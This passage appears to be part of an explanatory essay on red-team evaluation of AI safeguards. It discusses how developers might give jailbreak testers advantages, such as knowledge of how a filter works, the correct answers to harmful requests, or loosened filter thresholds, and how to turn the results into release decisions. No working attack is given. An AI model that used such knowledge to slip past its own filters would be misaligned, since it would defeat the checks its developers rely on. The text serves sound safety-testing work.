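The developer can't tell from this whether 0.32 is too high or too low. Knowing how a filter works might help an attacker as much as an extra month of effort or as much as an extra year, and nobody has measured which. The developer could estimate this by randomly choosing which testers are told how the filter works, then comparing how long each group takes. The experiment would need enough testers for some in both groups to succeed, and the result might not apply to a different safeguard or to attackers with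 different skills.

The right advantage to give testers also depends on what they lack. Clymer and colleagues consider telling testers the correct answers to the harmful requests in advance. A jailbreaker with no biology training could then recognise when the model had left something out or made a mistake, as a biologist would. The developer would have to stop testers from feeding the answer to the model and asking for it back. Telling a biologist how the filters work would instead make up for a lack of elicitation skill.

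Loosening a filter is easier to standardise, because the developer can change its threshold by the same amount in every test. It makes all the testers' existing methods work better, so it may be a fair way to simulate a slightly more skilled or patient attacker. It works poorly for simulating an attacker who finds a kind of attack that the filter wouldn't detect at any threshold.

Shah and colleagues think it is probably too conservative for developers to put in more skilled effort than an attacker would when measuring what an unprotected model can do. They leave open how much effort is enough, and they say that methods for turning red-team results into a number for deciding whether to release a model are underdeveloped. The UK AI Security Institute presents Clymer and colleagues' risk model as one way to do this. If the testers had extra help, a developer using the risk model would first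 have to estimate how long the testers would have taken without that help.
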